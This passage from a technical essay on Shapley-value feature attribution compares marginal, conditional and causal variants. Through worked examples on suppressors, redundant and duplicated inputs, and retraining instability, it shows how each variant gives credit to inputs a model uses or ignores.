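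The input x2 is relevant to this model and, by symmetry, gets half of the explained-variance credit. Its local value is 1.25x2 − 0.25x1, which is zero along a line of cases and within 0.1 of zero for about 7% of the population. This kind of cancellation can also happen when the inputs are independent, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's example of a relevant input with a value of zero.

An input can therefore have a conditional Shapley value of zero in one applicant's explanation and still have affected her score. An analyst can check for cancellation by looking at the separate contributions as well as their average. In this example, the analyst would see contributions of 0.3 and −0.3 and know that x2 affects the expected output.

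### Values close to zero

Estimates are rarely exactly zero, but a small value still limits how much an input can explain. Because contributions to explained variance cannot be negative, an input's credit is at least as large as any single contribution times its weight. With n inputs, its contributions to the empty coalition and to the coalition of all the other inputs each have a weight of 1/n. If one of ten inputs gets a credit equal to 1% of the output's variance, it explains at most 10% of the variance on its own, and at most 10% beyond what the other nine explain together.

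The guarantee is much weaker for the coalitions in between, because their weights are smaller. Let X2 to X10 be nine fair coins, let X1 be 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) = x1. A coin contributes only when it joins the coalition of the other eight coins without x1, where it raises the explained variance from 0% to 100%. That coalition has a weight of 1/90, so each coin gets only about 1.1% of the credit, while x1 gets 90%.

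The nine coins together determine the output completely, but a chart of importances would show nine negligible bars. Ordinary tabular data are unlikely to be so finely balanced. Still, the example shows that a threshold such as "ignore everything below 2%" has no general justification, particularly if the discarded inputs could be informative as a group.

### Redundant inputs

An input with zero credit must contribute nothing to any coalition, including the coalition of all the other inputs, so it is redundant for the output. But a redundant input can have nonzero credit. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows this with a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, where X1 is Gaussian with variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with variance 1.

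The ideal prediction of Y is simply X3, which has variance 3. Given X3, neither X1 nor X2 adds any information about Y, so both are redundant. But each is informative when X3 is missing. If X2 is the latest link that someone knows, the best prediction is X2, which has variance 2. If only X1 is available, the best prediction is X1, with variance 1. The contributions to explained variance in each order are:

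| Order in which the inputs join | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

X1 and X2 together get 7/6 out of a total of 3, or 39% of the credit, for a prediction that uses neither. One can read the averages as splitting each unit of variance equally among the inputs that carry it. All three inputs carry the noise that enters at X1, so each gets a third of that unit. X2 and X3 each get half of the unit that enters at X2. Only X3 carries the last unit, so it gets all of it, and its total is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 11/6.

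The same rule applies to longer chains, where the redundant inputs can receive most of the credit. With ten links and f(x) = x10, the only input the model uses gets 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1, which is about 2.9 out of a total of 10, or 29%. The nine redundant inputs get the other 71%.

Zheng and Raskutti conclude that averaging over coalitions suits attribution but not selecting inputs, and their method, MinShap, uses an input's smallest contribution instead of the average. The chain suggests that the average is the wrong statistic for someone who only wants to know whether an input is redundant. The relevant quantity is the input's contribution when it is added to all the others, which is zero for both X1 and X2.

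Reyero Lobo and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with two Gaussian inputs that have a correlation of 0.6. The outcome is a multiple of the first input. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 10,000 cases, estimated SAGE values, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The second input's importance was clearly non-zero, although the formula for the outcome does not include it.

Apart from scale, this is the example with f(x) = x1, so the exact shares are 0.82 and 0.18. Replacing the trees with a perfect model and using unlimited data would still give the second input 18% of the credit. In general, its share is ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. That is only 0.5% for a correlation of 0.1, but it approaches one half as the inputs become identical.

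### Suppressors

An unrelated input contributes nothing on its own, so any credit it gets must come from larger coalitions. Let Y and N be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let X1 = Y + N and X2 = N. The model f(x) = x1 − x2 recovers Y exactly by subtracting the noise. X2 is a suppressor because it is independent of Y but necessary for this exact recovery.

The best prediction from X1 alone explains half of the variance of Y, because the signal and the noise are equally strong. X2 alone explains none of it, and the two together explain all of it. X2 therefore contributes 0 when it comes first and ½ when it comes second, so it gets the average, a quarter of the credit, and X1 gets three quarters. If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, the suppressor's share is σ²/(2(1 + σ²)), which approaches one half as the noise grows.

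Switching to marginal values does not remove the credit. At a point (x1, x2), the marginal value of the suppressor is −x2, while its conditional value is x1/4 − x2/2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives similar formulas for a classification problem. The outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the first input is the outcome plus noise, and the second consists only of noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The paper compares four ways to define the value of a coalition, two of which use R², the share of the outcome's variance that a linear model explains:

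| Value of a coalition | Credit for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Marginal average of the output | Non-zero, proportional to x2 |
| Conditional average of the output | Non-zero, depends on both inputs |
| R², with a separate model for each coalition | Non-zero |
| R², approximated from the two-input model alone | Zero |

The formula for separate models gives the suppressor negative credit because the paper scales each model's weights to length 1. With least-squares weights, adding an input cannot lower the R², and the suppressor's credit is positive, as in the Gaussian example.

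The zero in the last row also needs careful interpretation. Whatever the coalition, the approximation assigns each input its weight in the two-input model multiplied by its own correlation with the outcome. An input that is uncorrelated with the outcome therefore always gets zero. Martin and Haufe, one of whom co-wrote that paper, now describe the zero as specific to the example and the approximation.

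*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a practical example of a suppressor. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model compares each patient's reading with what is typical at that age. Age, the suppressor, then gets credit although it does not predict the disease. The paper concludes that when an audit finds high importance for a protected attribute, the model need not be "using" that attribute for prediction, because the attribute may only be helping to remove irrelevant variation.

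The program does use age, since entering a different age with the same blood pressure changes the score. But in the Gaussian version, the score equals Y and is independent of X2, even though X2 gets a quarter of the credit. In the same way, a protected attribute can get substantial credit even when the distribution of scores is identical in every group, so an auditor who wants to know whether scores differ between groups has to compare the scores themselves.

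### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe call their causal remedy for suppressors cc-Shapley, for "causal context". It keeps the Shapley weights but changes the contribution of input j to coalition S to

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that someone sets the inputs in S to given values from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Input j is only observed, so the method treats the input under study differently from the inputs that form its context.

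In the breakfast example, carbohydrate intake is informative about diabetes only to someone who observes the glucose reading. If someone sets the reading by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast's contribution is zero. Carbohydrate intake still provides context for the glucose reading, so glucose gets the credit for the benefit of taking breakfast into account.

Martin and Haufe assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that carbohydrate intake is Gaussian with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. For a patient with an intake of 100 and a glucose reading of 133, the probability of diabetes is 28% given the reading alone and about 0.1% given both inputs.

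| Method | Carbohydrates (percentage points) | Glucose (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | −14.0 | −0.8 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.8 |

The conditional values add up to the full drop of almost 15 points from the average. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method gives up efficiency, and here the cc-Shapley values account for less than one point of the drop. The cc-Shapley values measure how each input is associated with the disease, without the associations that arise from observing a common effect. A doctor who asked why the model was so confident that this patient is healthy would get no useful answer from them.

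The guarantee of zero applies to any input that has no open path to the outcome in the causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. A path is closed if two of its arrows point into the same variable, as the arrows from breakfast and diabetes both point into glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that setting other inputs by intervention cannot open such a path, whereas observing them can.

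This guarantee does not cover every unrelated input, which is an advantage. In the exclusive-or example, each coin is independent of the outcome, but both coins cause it, so they have open paths and keep their credit. Martin and Haufe make the same point with the product of two fair coins. They code the coins as 0 and 1, but their claim that each coin is uninformative on its own holds only if the coins are coded as −1 and 1.

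Intervening on every input, including the one under study, would go too far. Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley, which does this, and find that it assigns zero to glucose as well as carbohydrates. The measure is purely causal, and neither input causes diabetes. This would be a problem in much of medical diagnosis, where the inputs are often symptoms of the outcome.

Their experiments mostly confirm that the method works as the theory predicts. They generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight inputs and an outcome, and studied how the regression coefficient of one input changed when a second input was added as context. When the second input was mainly a common effect of the first input and the outcome, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot. Setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost the same as for the first input alone. The method did not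 need the true graph in this experiment, because an existing algorithm can recover it from data when the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian.

A second simulation is built so that a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes. The other inputs are two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values associate high BMI with a lower risk, which could badly mislead a reader. The cc-Shapley values correctly associate it with a higher risk. They also equal the values computed from BMI alone, because neither blood-sugar measure influences BMI or diabetes in this simulation.

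The one test on real data concerns signalling proteins in cells, for which biologists have worked out a causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from those of seven others. For two of these, PKC and P38, conditional Shapley values were often negative where the simple association with PKA was positive. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the simple association. That fits the theory, but there is no independent record of the correct attributions. Martin and Haufe also computed both sets of values on data simulated from a model fitted to the known graph, so the test shows how the two methods differ but not which is more accurate.

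The method is hard to use in practice because the analyst needs the causal graph and must assume that no hidden variable influences two of the variables in it. The analyst must also fit two models for each input and coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with every added input.

A more basic difficulty for an audit is that cc-Shapley explains the outcome, not a particular model. It uses the best possible predictions of Y, so two banks with the same applicants and very different models would get the same values. Martin and Haufe mention that one can add the model's output to the causal graph, with an arrow from every input the model uses, and explain that output instead. But then any suppressor the model uses has a direct arrow to the output, so its value is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

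## Credit for inputs the model never reads

A suppressor gets credit because it improves the model's predictions. But an input can have a non-zero conditional Shapley value even if the model doesn't use it, as the Gaussian example with f(x) = x1 showed. Some researchers consider this a serious enough flaw to reject the conditional value function, while others see it as a reason to use that function.

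### Two identical inputs

Janzing and colleagues use a small example to object to conditional values. The model is again f(x) = x1, but both inputs are now binary and always equal, with half of all cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1).

| Known inputs | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Under the conditional rule, x2 contributes x2 − 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Since x2 = x1, its Shapley value is (x1 − 1/2)/2, which is 1/4 at (1, 1) and −1/4 at (0, 0). The value of x1 is the same. Under the marginal rule, x2 contributes nothing in either order, so its value is 0 and x1 gets the whole difference from the average, x1 − 1/2.

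A second program, g(x) = x2, uses the other column. The two programs give the same output in every real case, so their conditional averages are the same, and so are their conditional Shapley values. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from these values which column the program uses, however much data they had. The marginal values do distinguish the two programs, because all the credit moves from x1 to x2.

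In the example, x2 gets half the credit even though changing its value never changes the model f. Janzing and colleagues reconcile this with the null-player property of Shapley values by separating f from the game v. The game v can be treated as a function of two switches, each of which is on when the corresponding input is known. In the case (1, 1), turning on the switch for x2 alone raises v from 1/2 to 1, so x2 is not a null player in v.

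Other papers also trace the problem to the value function v. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, distinguish "game-theoretic axioms", which concern v, from "functional axioms", which concern f. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) attributes such surprises to the value function, not to the Shapley value itself.

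A guarantee about f therefore requires a separate axiom, such as Sundararajan and Najmi's "dummy" axiom, which requires a value of zero for every input f doesn't use. Marginal values satisfy it because, if f ignores x_j, it makes no difference whether that column holds the applicant's value or someone else's, so v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S. A non-zero marginal value, computed exactly, thus proves that f uses the input. An input that f does use can still get zero. In a linear model, for example, an applicant with exactly average income gets zero for income, however large its coefficient.

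Not every property of v should carry over to f. Let f(x) = x1 + x2, where the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Suppose x1 is 2 in 10% of cases and x2 is 2 in 90%. At (2, 2), x1 gets 0.9 and x2 gets 0.1 under both rules, although f is symmetric in the two inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi count such results as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply, convincingly, that the more unusual value moves the output further from its average. So the dummy axiom needs a justification beyond its resemblance to the null-player property.

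### How much credit an unused input can get

In Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a failure of the dummy axiom, the unused input gets as much credit as the one that determines the output. The model is f(x, y) = y², and the population has three kinds of case:

| Share of cases | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost half | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Very few | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The average output is about 2.5, so the rare case is 22.5 above average. Only that case has x = 5, so knowing x = 5 is enough to know that y = 5. Whichever input is considered first gets credit for the whole 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so x and y get 11.25 each. In the common cases, x gets almost no credit, because knowing x = 1 barely changes the expected output.

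Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on real data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would have progressed a year later. The data include ten inputs for each patient: age, sex, BMI, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They used Lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the trained model used only BMI, blood pressure and one of the blood measurements. Conditional Shapley values still gave non-zero credit to the seven unused inputs, while attributions based on a fixed baseline gave them none.

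Some of that credit probably comes from the estimation method. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated each conditional average from the training patients who matched the patient's known inputs exactly. If nobody else has the same blood reading, only the patient herself matches, and the estimate equals the model's prediction for her. When all of a patient's values are unique, the ten inputs get equal shares whatever the model does. Accepting near matches as well reduced this problem, but the results then depended on how near a match had to be. The experiment confirms that unused inputs can get credit in practice, but it doesn't reliably measure how much credit the conditional definition would give them.

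*True to the Model or True to the Data?* provides a cleaner test because it uses a formula for Gaussian inputs instead of exact matches. The data come from a US health survey of 25,535 people, and a linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI is not an input to the model, so its marginal value is zero. When the researchers included BMI as a fifth player, its conditional value was non-zero and the importance of the other four fell relative to the total.

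An analyst can thus give credit to a column that the program never received. Conditional values must add up to the same total however many columns the analyst lists, so any net credit for BMI reduces the combined credit of the other inputs. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different lists of columns can get different values for age. Adding an unused column does not change the marginal values of the others.

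### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal values also supports the dummy axiom. It has three steps:

1. An attribution should identify what drives the program's output.
2. The numbers that enter the program can differ from the real attributes of the person they describe, so an analyst can set them separately.
3. To find the effect of some inputs, the analyst should therefore set them by hand and let the rest vary as they do in the population.

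The average output in that hypothetical experiment is the marginal value function:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The argument has the advantage of needing no theory of how income, debt and age affect one another. The only causal fact it uses is that a program's inputs determine its output.

Whether an attribution should identify what drives the output depends on what its user wants to learn. That goal suits an auditor who wants to know which columns a bank's program uses, but not a biologist who trains a model to learn about a disease and would happily replace it with another that predicts equally well. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* goes further and argues that even understanding how a model responds requires accounting for the dependence between its inputs.

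An analyst with access to a program can type any number into any field, so they can set its inputs separately from the real attributes. But what counts as a separate input depends on where the program begins. If the program receives height and weight and calculates BMI itself, nobody can change BMI alone without rewriting the program. If BMI is its own field, an analyst can enter a figure that contradicts the height and weight, though the output for an impossible person may be a poor guide to how the program treats real people.

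The separation between the program's inputs and the person's attributes does much of the work in this argument. *Causal Shapley Values* intervenes on the attributes instead, so its results depend on why the inputs are correlated. Its values equal the marginal ones if the correlation comes from a common cause, and the conditional ones if the inputs influence each other. Applied to the earlier Gaussian example, with f(x) = x1, a correlation of 0.6 and the case (1, 1), its definition gives:

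| Source of the correlation | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | 1 | 0 |
| x1 influences x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 influences x1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Each influences the other | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Unused inputs are therefore guaranteed zero credit when we intervene on the program's inputs and leave the person unchanged. Causal reasoning alone does not guarantee this.

The step from intervening to the marginal average also needs an extra assumption. An analyst can set the left-out inputs to a fixed baseline, or draw each one independently from its own distribution. Both methods give unused inputs zero, just as the marginal average does, but they disagree about the inputs that the program uses. Let f(x) = x1 × x2, and let the inputs be two coins, coded 0 and 1, that always match. At (1, 1), the two inputs get equal credit, but the amount depends on the method:

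| Treatment of left-out inputs | Credit for each input |
|---|---|
| Set to a baseline of 0 | 0.5 |
| Drawn independently of one another | 0.375 |
| Drawn together from the same case (marginal) | 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues get the marginal average because their hypothetical experiment leaves the remaining inputs undisturbed, so these keep their usual correlations with one another. That assumption is natural, but others are sensible too. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may be better served by a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that the explanation covers only the inputs she can control. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version with independent draws as the clearest, although an explanation can be clear and still address the wrong question.

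### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules in simulations with linear models. They took the correct attribution for an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. One set of simulations had three correlated Gaussian inputs, one of them unused, and another had ten inputs, three of them unused. They ran the three-input simulation 1,000 times, with new coefficients, correlations and cases each time.

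A further test used real smartphone data with 10,299 records and 561 columns. Each of 1,000 runs trained a linear model to predict one randomly chosen column from three others, also chosen at random, and then explained its prediction for a randomly chosen record.

Marginal values had smaller errors than conditional values, and in the Gaussian simulations they were especially precise for the unused inputs. But the errors were measured against a formula that, for a linear model, is the marginal Shapley value, whatever the correlations. The marginal errors can therefore come only from sampling, while the conditional errors also include the difference between the two definitions. The experiments are a useful measure of how far the definitions diverge on correlated data, but they don't show that the marginal rule is the right one, because they assume the formula is correct.

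### Rozenfeld's objection

A stronger form of the causal case appears in work by Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, who calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound". The analysis starts from a linear model with two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of ρ. If their coefficients are β1 and β2, the conditional value of x1 is

φ_1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

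When β1 is zero, this gives the unused input ρβ2x1/2, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The term in brackets, which Rozenfeld finds hard to interpret, describes a gain and a loss for x1. The gain is half of ρβ2x1, which is the effect of x2 predicted from x1. The loss is half of the effect of x1 predicted from x2.

Rozenfeld then shows that the conditional value is the average of two causal Shapley values that assume opposite causal directions, using a type that always reveals a cause before its effect. In the Gaussian example at (1, 1), if x1 causes x2, x1 comes first and the values are (1, 0). If x2 causes x1, x2 comes first and the values are (0.4, 0.6). Their average is the conditional value, (0.7, 0.3). Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional rule amounts to inventing a causal link in each direction wherever there is a correlation, and so confuses correlation with causation.

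The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for every use of conditional values. The two causal stories correspond to the two orders in which one can reveal two inputs. Every Shapley value averages over such orders, so the calculation does not require a causal reading. Someone who learns that a patient has a high BMI will expect a large waist measurement without supposing that BMI causes it. Rozenfeld's point is a good reason not to read the 0.3 as the effect of x2, but 0.3 may still be a sensible measure of what x2 reveals about the output.

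Rozenfeld accepts that marginal values also have problems, since computing them can require running the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a 15-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld treats these as practical problems, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and says analysts can often reduce them.

### The case for crediting unused inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that it is an advantage for conditional values to be the same for two programs with identical outputs. In their view, these values measure how much a model depends on the information in each input, not on the input's place in a formula.

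Developers can easily change which inputs appear in a formula. Suppose a program uses x1, and in real cases the other inputs together determine x1. A developer can replace x1 with a calculation from those other inputs. The new program never reads x1, so x1's marginal Shapley value is zero, but every real person gets the same output as before.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for the two networks.

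The marginal Shapley value of zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know whether the predictions still track sex. Conditional Shapley values can reflect that tracking, but they would also give sex credit if a developer had never considered it and had merely used correlated inputs.

A second experiment tests whether conditional values measure predictive information. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no inputs about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions of inputs and calculated how much accuracy each input added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values for the original forest. This agreement depends on the original forest being close to the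 ideal predictor, but it supports the claim that conditional values can describe how informative an input is about the outcome.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee reach a similar position from the laws of probability in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). They interpret v(S) as the model's prediction when only the inputs in S are known. They prove that the conditional average is the only extension of a model to partial inputs that is consistent with both the model and the data distribution.

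The two matching coins show what can go wrong otherwise. With f(x) = x1 × x2, the average output is 0.5. Under the marginal rule, learning x1 moves the prediction to 0.5 if x1 = 1 and to 0 if x1 = 0. These predictions average 0.25, so before looking at the coin, a person using them would expect to lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 on average, which a consistent forecaster cannot expect. Under the conditional rule, the predictions are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

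This argument is strong if v(S) is a forecast from partial information, but v(S) does not need to be consistent in this way if it is the result of an experiment on the program, as Janzing and colleagues intend. *Explaining by Removing* recommends conditional averages for finding hidden influences on a model and for discovering relationships in the world. It also warns that they can make unused inputs look important, and suggests interventional methods for users who care about how the model calculates its predictions.

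### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute remains open. Gnasso, who works on conditional values, writes that it would be wrong to present them as the only defensible kind. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the application, and supports this with two experiments, one favouring each side. It calls marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

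In the experiment that favours marginal values, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then started from the top and set up to ten inputs to their population means, one at a time. After each change they recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

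A small example shows why. Let the risk score be x1 + 0.2x3, where x2 is unused but has a correlation of 0.6 with x1, and x3 is independent of both. For an applicant at (1, 1, 1), the two methods give:

| Input | Marginal value | Conditional value | Fall in the score if set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| x2 (unused) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An applicant who follows the conditional ranking changes x2 second and gains nothing from that change. In a linear model, setting an input to its mean lowers the score by exactly that input's marginal value, so no ranking can do better than the marginal one on this test. The result was therefore certain in advance, but it illustrates the harm of using the wrong values for this purpose.

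It is also only a partial guide to what applicants should do. The experiment changes one number in the program at a time, but a better job may change a borrower's income, debts and savings together. Borrowers also cannot change some of the inputs.

The experiment that favours conditional values aims to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. The researchers used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they would know the right answer. The simulated response was the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with each kind of value. Both rankings did better than chance, but at each position in the list the conditional ranking had found more of the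 40 true genes.

The reason is that Lasso tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the others, and the one it keeps may be the wrong gene. Suppose the model uses a bystander gene that has a correlation of 0.9 with a true gene it has dropped. The true gene's marginal value is zero, so it falls to the bottom of the list. Its explained-variance credit is ρ²/2, or about 40%, which puts it back among the candidates for further testing. The paper cites this as evidence that the dummy axiom is not a good rule for every purpose.

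The bystander still gets the other 60% and ranks higher. Conditional values therefore help a biologist who can test several candidates in the laboratory, but they do not identify which of two correlated genes is the cause. They are also values for the trained model, so if it predicts badly, they may describe the disease inaccurately despite being "true to the data."

The researchers got the same benefit more easily by replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a related method that tends to share weight among correlated inputs. Using marginal values, they found more of the true genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and did about as well as they had with Lasso's conditional values. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. A biologist can make this switch because she is free to choose the model, but an auditor has to explain the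 model the bank uses.

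## Duplicate and overlapping inputs

Elastic Net shares weight among correlated inputs when it fits a model, whereas conditional Shapley values share credit among them regardless of which ones the model uses. Exact copies receive equal credit, so we can calculate how duplicating a column changes the ranking of inputs.

### Equal credit for identical copies

Suppose k columns always hold the same value, perhaps because a bank merged several databases that all record an applicant's debt. Once one copy is known, the others add nothing to the conditional value function, so a copy contributes only if it comes before all the other copies in the random order. This happens in 1/k of the orders. Whichever copy comes first would make the same contribution, so each gets 1/k of the group's credit, even if the program reads only one of them.

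Now let f(x) = x1 + 0.6z, where X1 and Z are independent standard Gaussian inputs. X1 explains 1 unit of the output's variance and Z explains 0.36. Copying X1 divides its credit among X1 and its copies but leaves Z's credit unchanged, because X1 and Z are independent and the model adds their effects. The table also gives the average absolute local value, which most published charts show.

| Columns holding X1 | Explained-variance credit: each X1 column | Explained-variance credit: Z | Average absolute value: each X1 column | Average absolute value: Z |
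|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With three columns, Z ranks first by explained-variance credit although it explains only about a quarter of the variance. By average absolute value, Z ranks first with just two columns. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, describe the same problem for dependent inputs in general, which can rank below independent inputs that are less informative. A low rank may therefore mean only that the dataset stores the same information in several places.

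Marginal values depend on how the formula uses the copies. If X1 and X2 are identical with mean zero, the following three programs give the same output in every real case:

| Program | Marginal value of x1 | Marginal value of x2 | Conditional value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 0 | x1/2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | x1/2 | x1/2 | x1/2 |
| 2x1 − x2 | 2x1 | −x1 | x1/2 |

Marginal values avoid the dilution if the program reads a single copy. If it averages three copies, marginal values also give each a third of the credit, and Z again ranks first. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the path-dependent method for trees gives no credit to a copy that no tree splits on, because the trees contain no information about that column.

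Marginal values can also be very large. Replacing the third program with (1 + t)x1 − tx2 leaves every real output unchanged, but the marginal values become (1 + t)x1 and −tx1, which grow without limit as t increases. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with conditional values, since models with similar predictions have similar conditional values. For the Shapley value, if the predictions of two models differ by ε in root mean square, an input's conditional values differ by at most ε. This stability prevents an auditor from using conditional values to tell which column a program reads, but it is useful to a firm that retrains its model every month and wants consistent explanations.

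### Which columns count as players

A duplicate can also change the credit of inputs it does not copy. Kumar and colleagues consider two inputs, A and B, and add a column C that always equals B. Write Δ(A, S) for the contribution of A to coalition S. The conditional value of A is:

Without C: φ_A = ½Δ(A, ∅) + ½Δ(A, {B})

With C: φ_A = ⅓Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔Δ(A, {B})

The weights change because A now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. The extra column changes A's value by (Δ(A, {B}) − Δ(A, ∅))/6, which is the second line minus the first. The change is zero if A contributes the same amount whether or not B is known, as Z did in the previous example.

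In the loan example at the start, income contributed −6 when it came first and −12 when debt was already known. If those scores are conditional averages and the bank's file lists debt twice, the values become:

| Input | Debt listed once | Debt listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −9 | −10 |
| Debt | −15 | −7 |
| Second debt column | | −7 |

The largest factor in the applicant's low score changes from debt to income, although her circumstances and the bank's decisions are exactly as before.

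Duplicating an input can raise or lower the total credit given to that input and its copies. In the Gaussian example with f(x) = x1 and a correlation of 0.6, the unused input x2 had 18% of the explained-variance credit. Adding one copy of x2 raises their combined share to 24%, and further copies push it towards 36%, which is what x2 explains on its own. In the exclusive-or example, copying one coin lowers the combined share of that coin and its copy. The other coin's share rises from a half to two thirds, since it contributes only when it comes after at least one of the two identical coins.

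Someone must decide which columns count as players, and Kumar and colleagues see no obvious rule for this. They imagine that B is a sensitive attribute and C is a non-sensitive column that matches it perfectly. Two people auditing the same function for fairness would then report different numbers if only one of them listed C. Removing duplicates before the analysis resolves the discrepancy, but here it means dropping either B or C, and a reader might care a great deal which one remains.

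Columns in real datasets more often overlap than match exactly. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of overlapping columns on simulated data with two informative inputs and a yes/no outcome. They added two redundant columns, which were random linear combinations of the informative ones, and two "nuisance" columns of pure noise. They then trained a neural network on all six columns, with the same hidden layers as the original two-column network. The SHAP values of the six columns, added together, did not match those from the two-column network. Barr and colleagues do not quantify the gap, and part of it may come from retraining, because the second network may have learned a different function. Their experiment used the SHAP package with background data, so it does not test conditional values.

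Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, tested the effect of duplicating an input. They generated outcomes from a linear formula with five inputs, two of them dependent, and trained boosted trees on 2,000 cases. They then added an exact copy of one dependent input and trained a new model. The average error rose from 0.073 to 0.150 for conditional values and from 0.082 to 0.110 for marginal values. The benchmark was each input's coefficient in the formula times its value. It assigns the copy zero, so any method that divides credit among copies must score worse on it. The size of the increase still shows how much one redundant column can change the attributions.

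### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has mostly been fixed. When a firm retrains its model, correlated inputs can also swap places in the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: whenever one input has a larger attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
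- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking places one input of every pair above the other, without ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce a model in which the first has the larger attribution and another in which the second does. The proof is short. Suppose the two inputs are income and debt. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful for the models in which debt has the larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

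This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that models disagree about the order of the inputs. No single order can match models that disagree, so what matters is how often retrained models do. Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that retrained models can disagree. Suppose that swapping two inputs leaves the distribution of the data and outcomes unchanged, and that the type of model has no built-in preference for either input. Then, for any model that gives the two inputs different attributions, swapping their roles produces another model that predicts equally well and ranks them in the opposite order.

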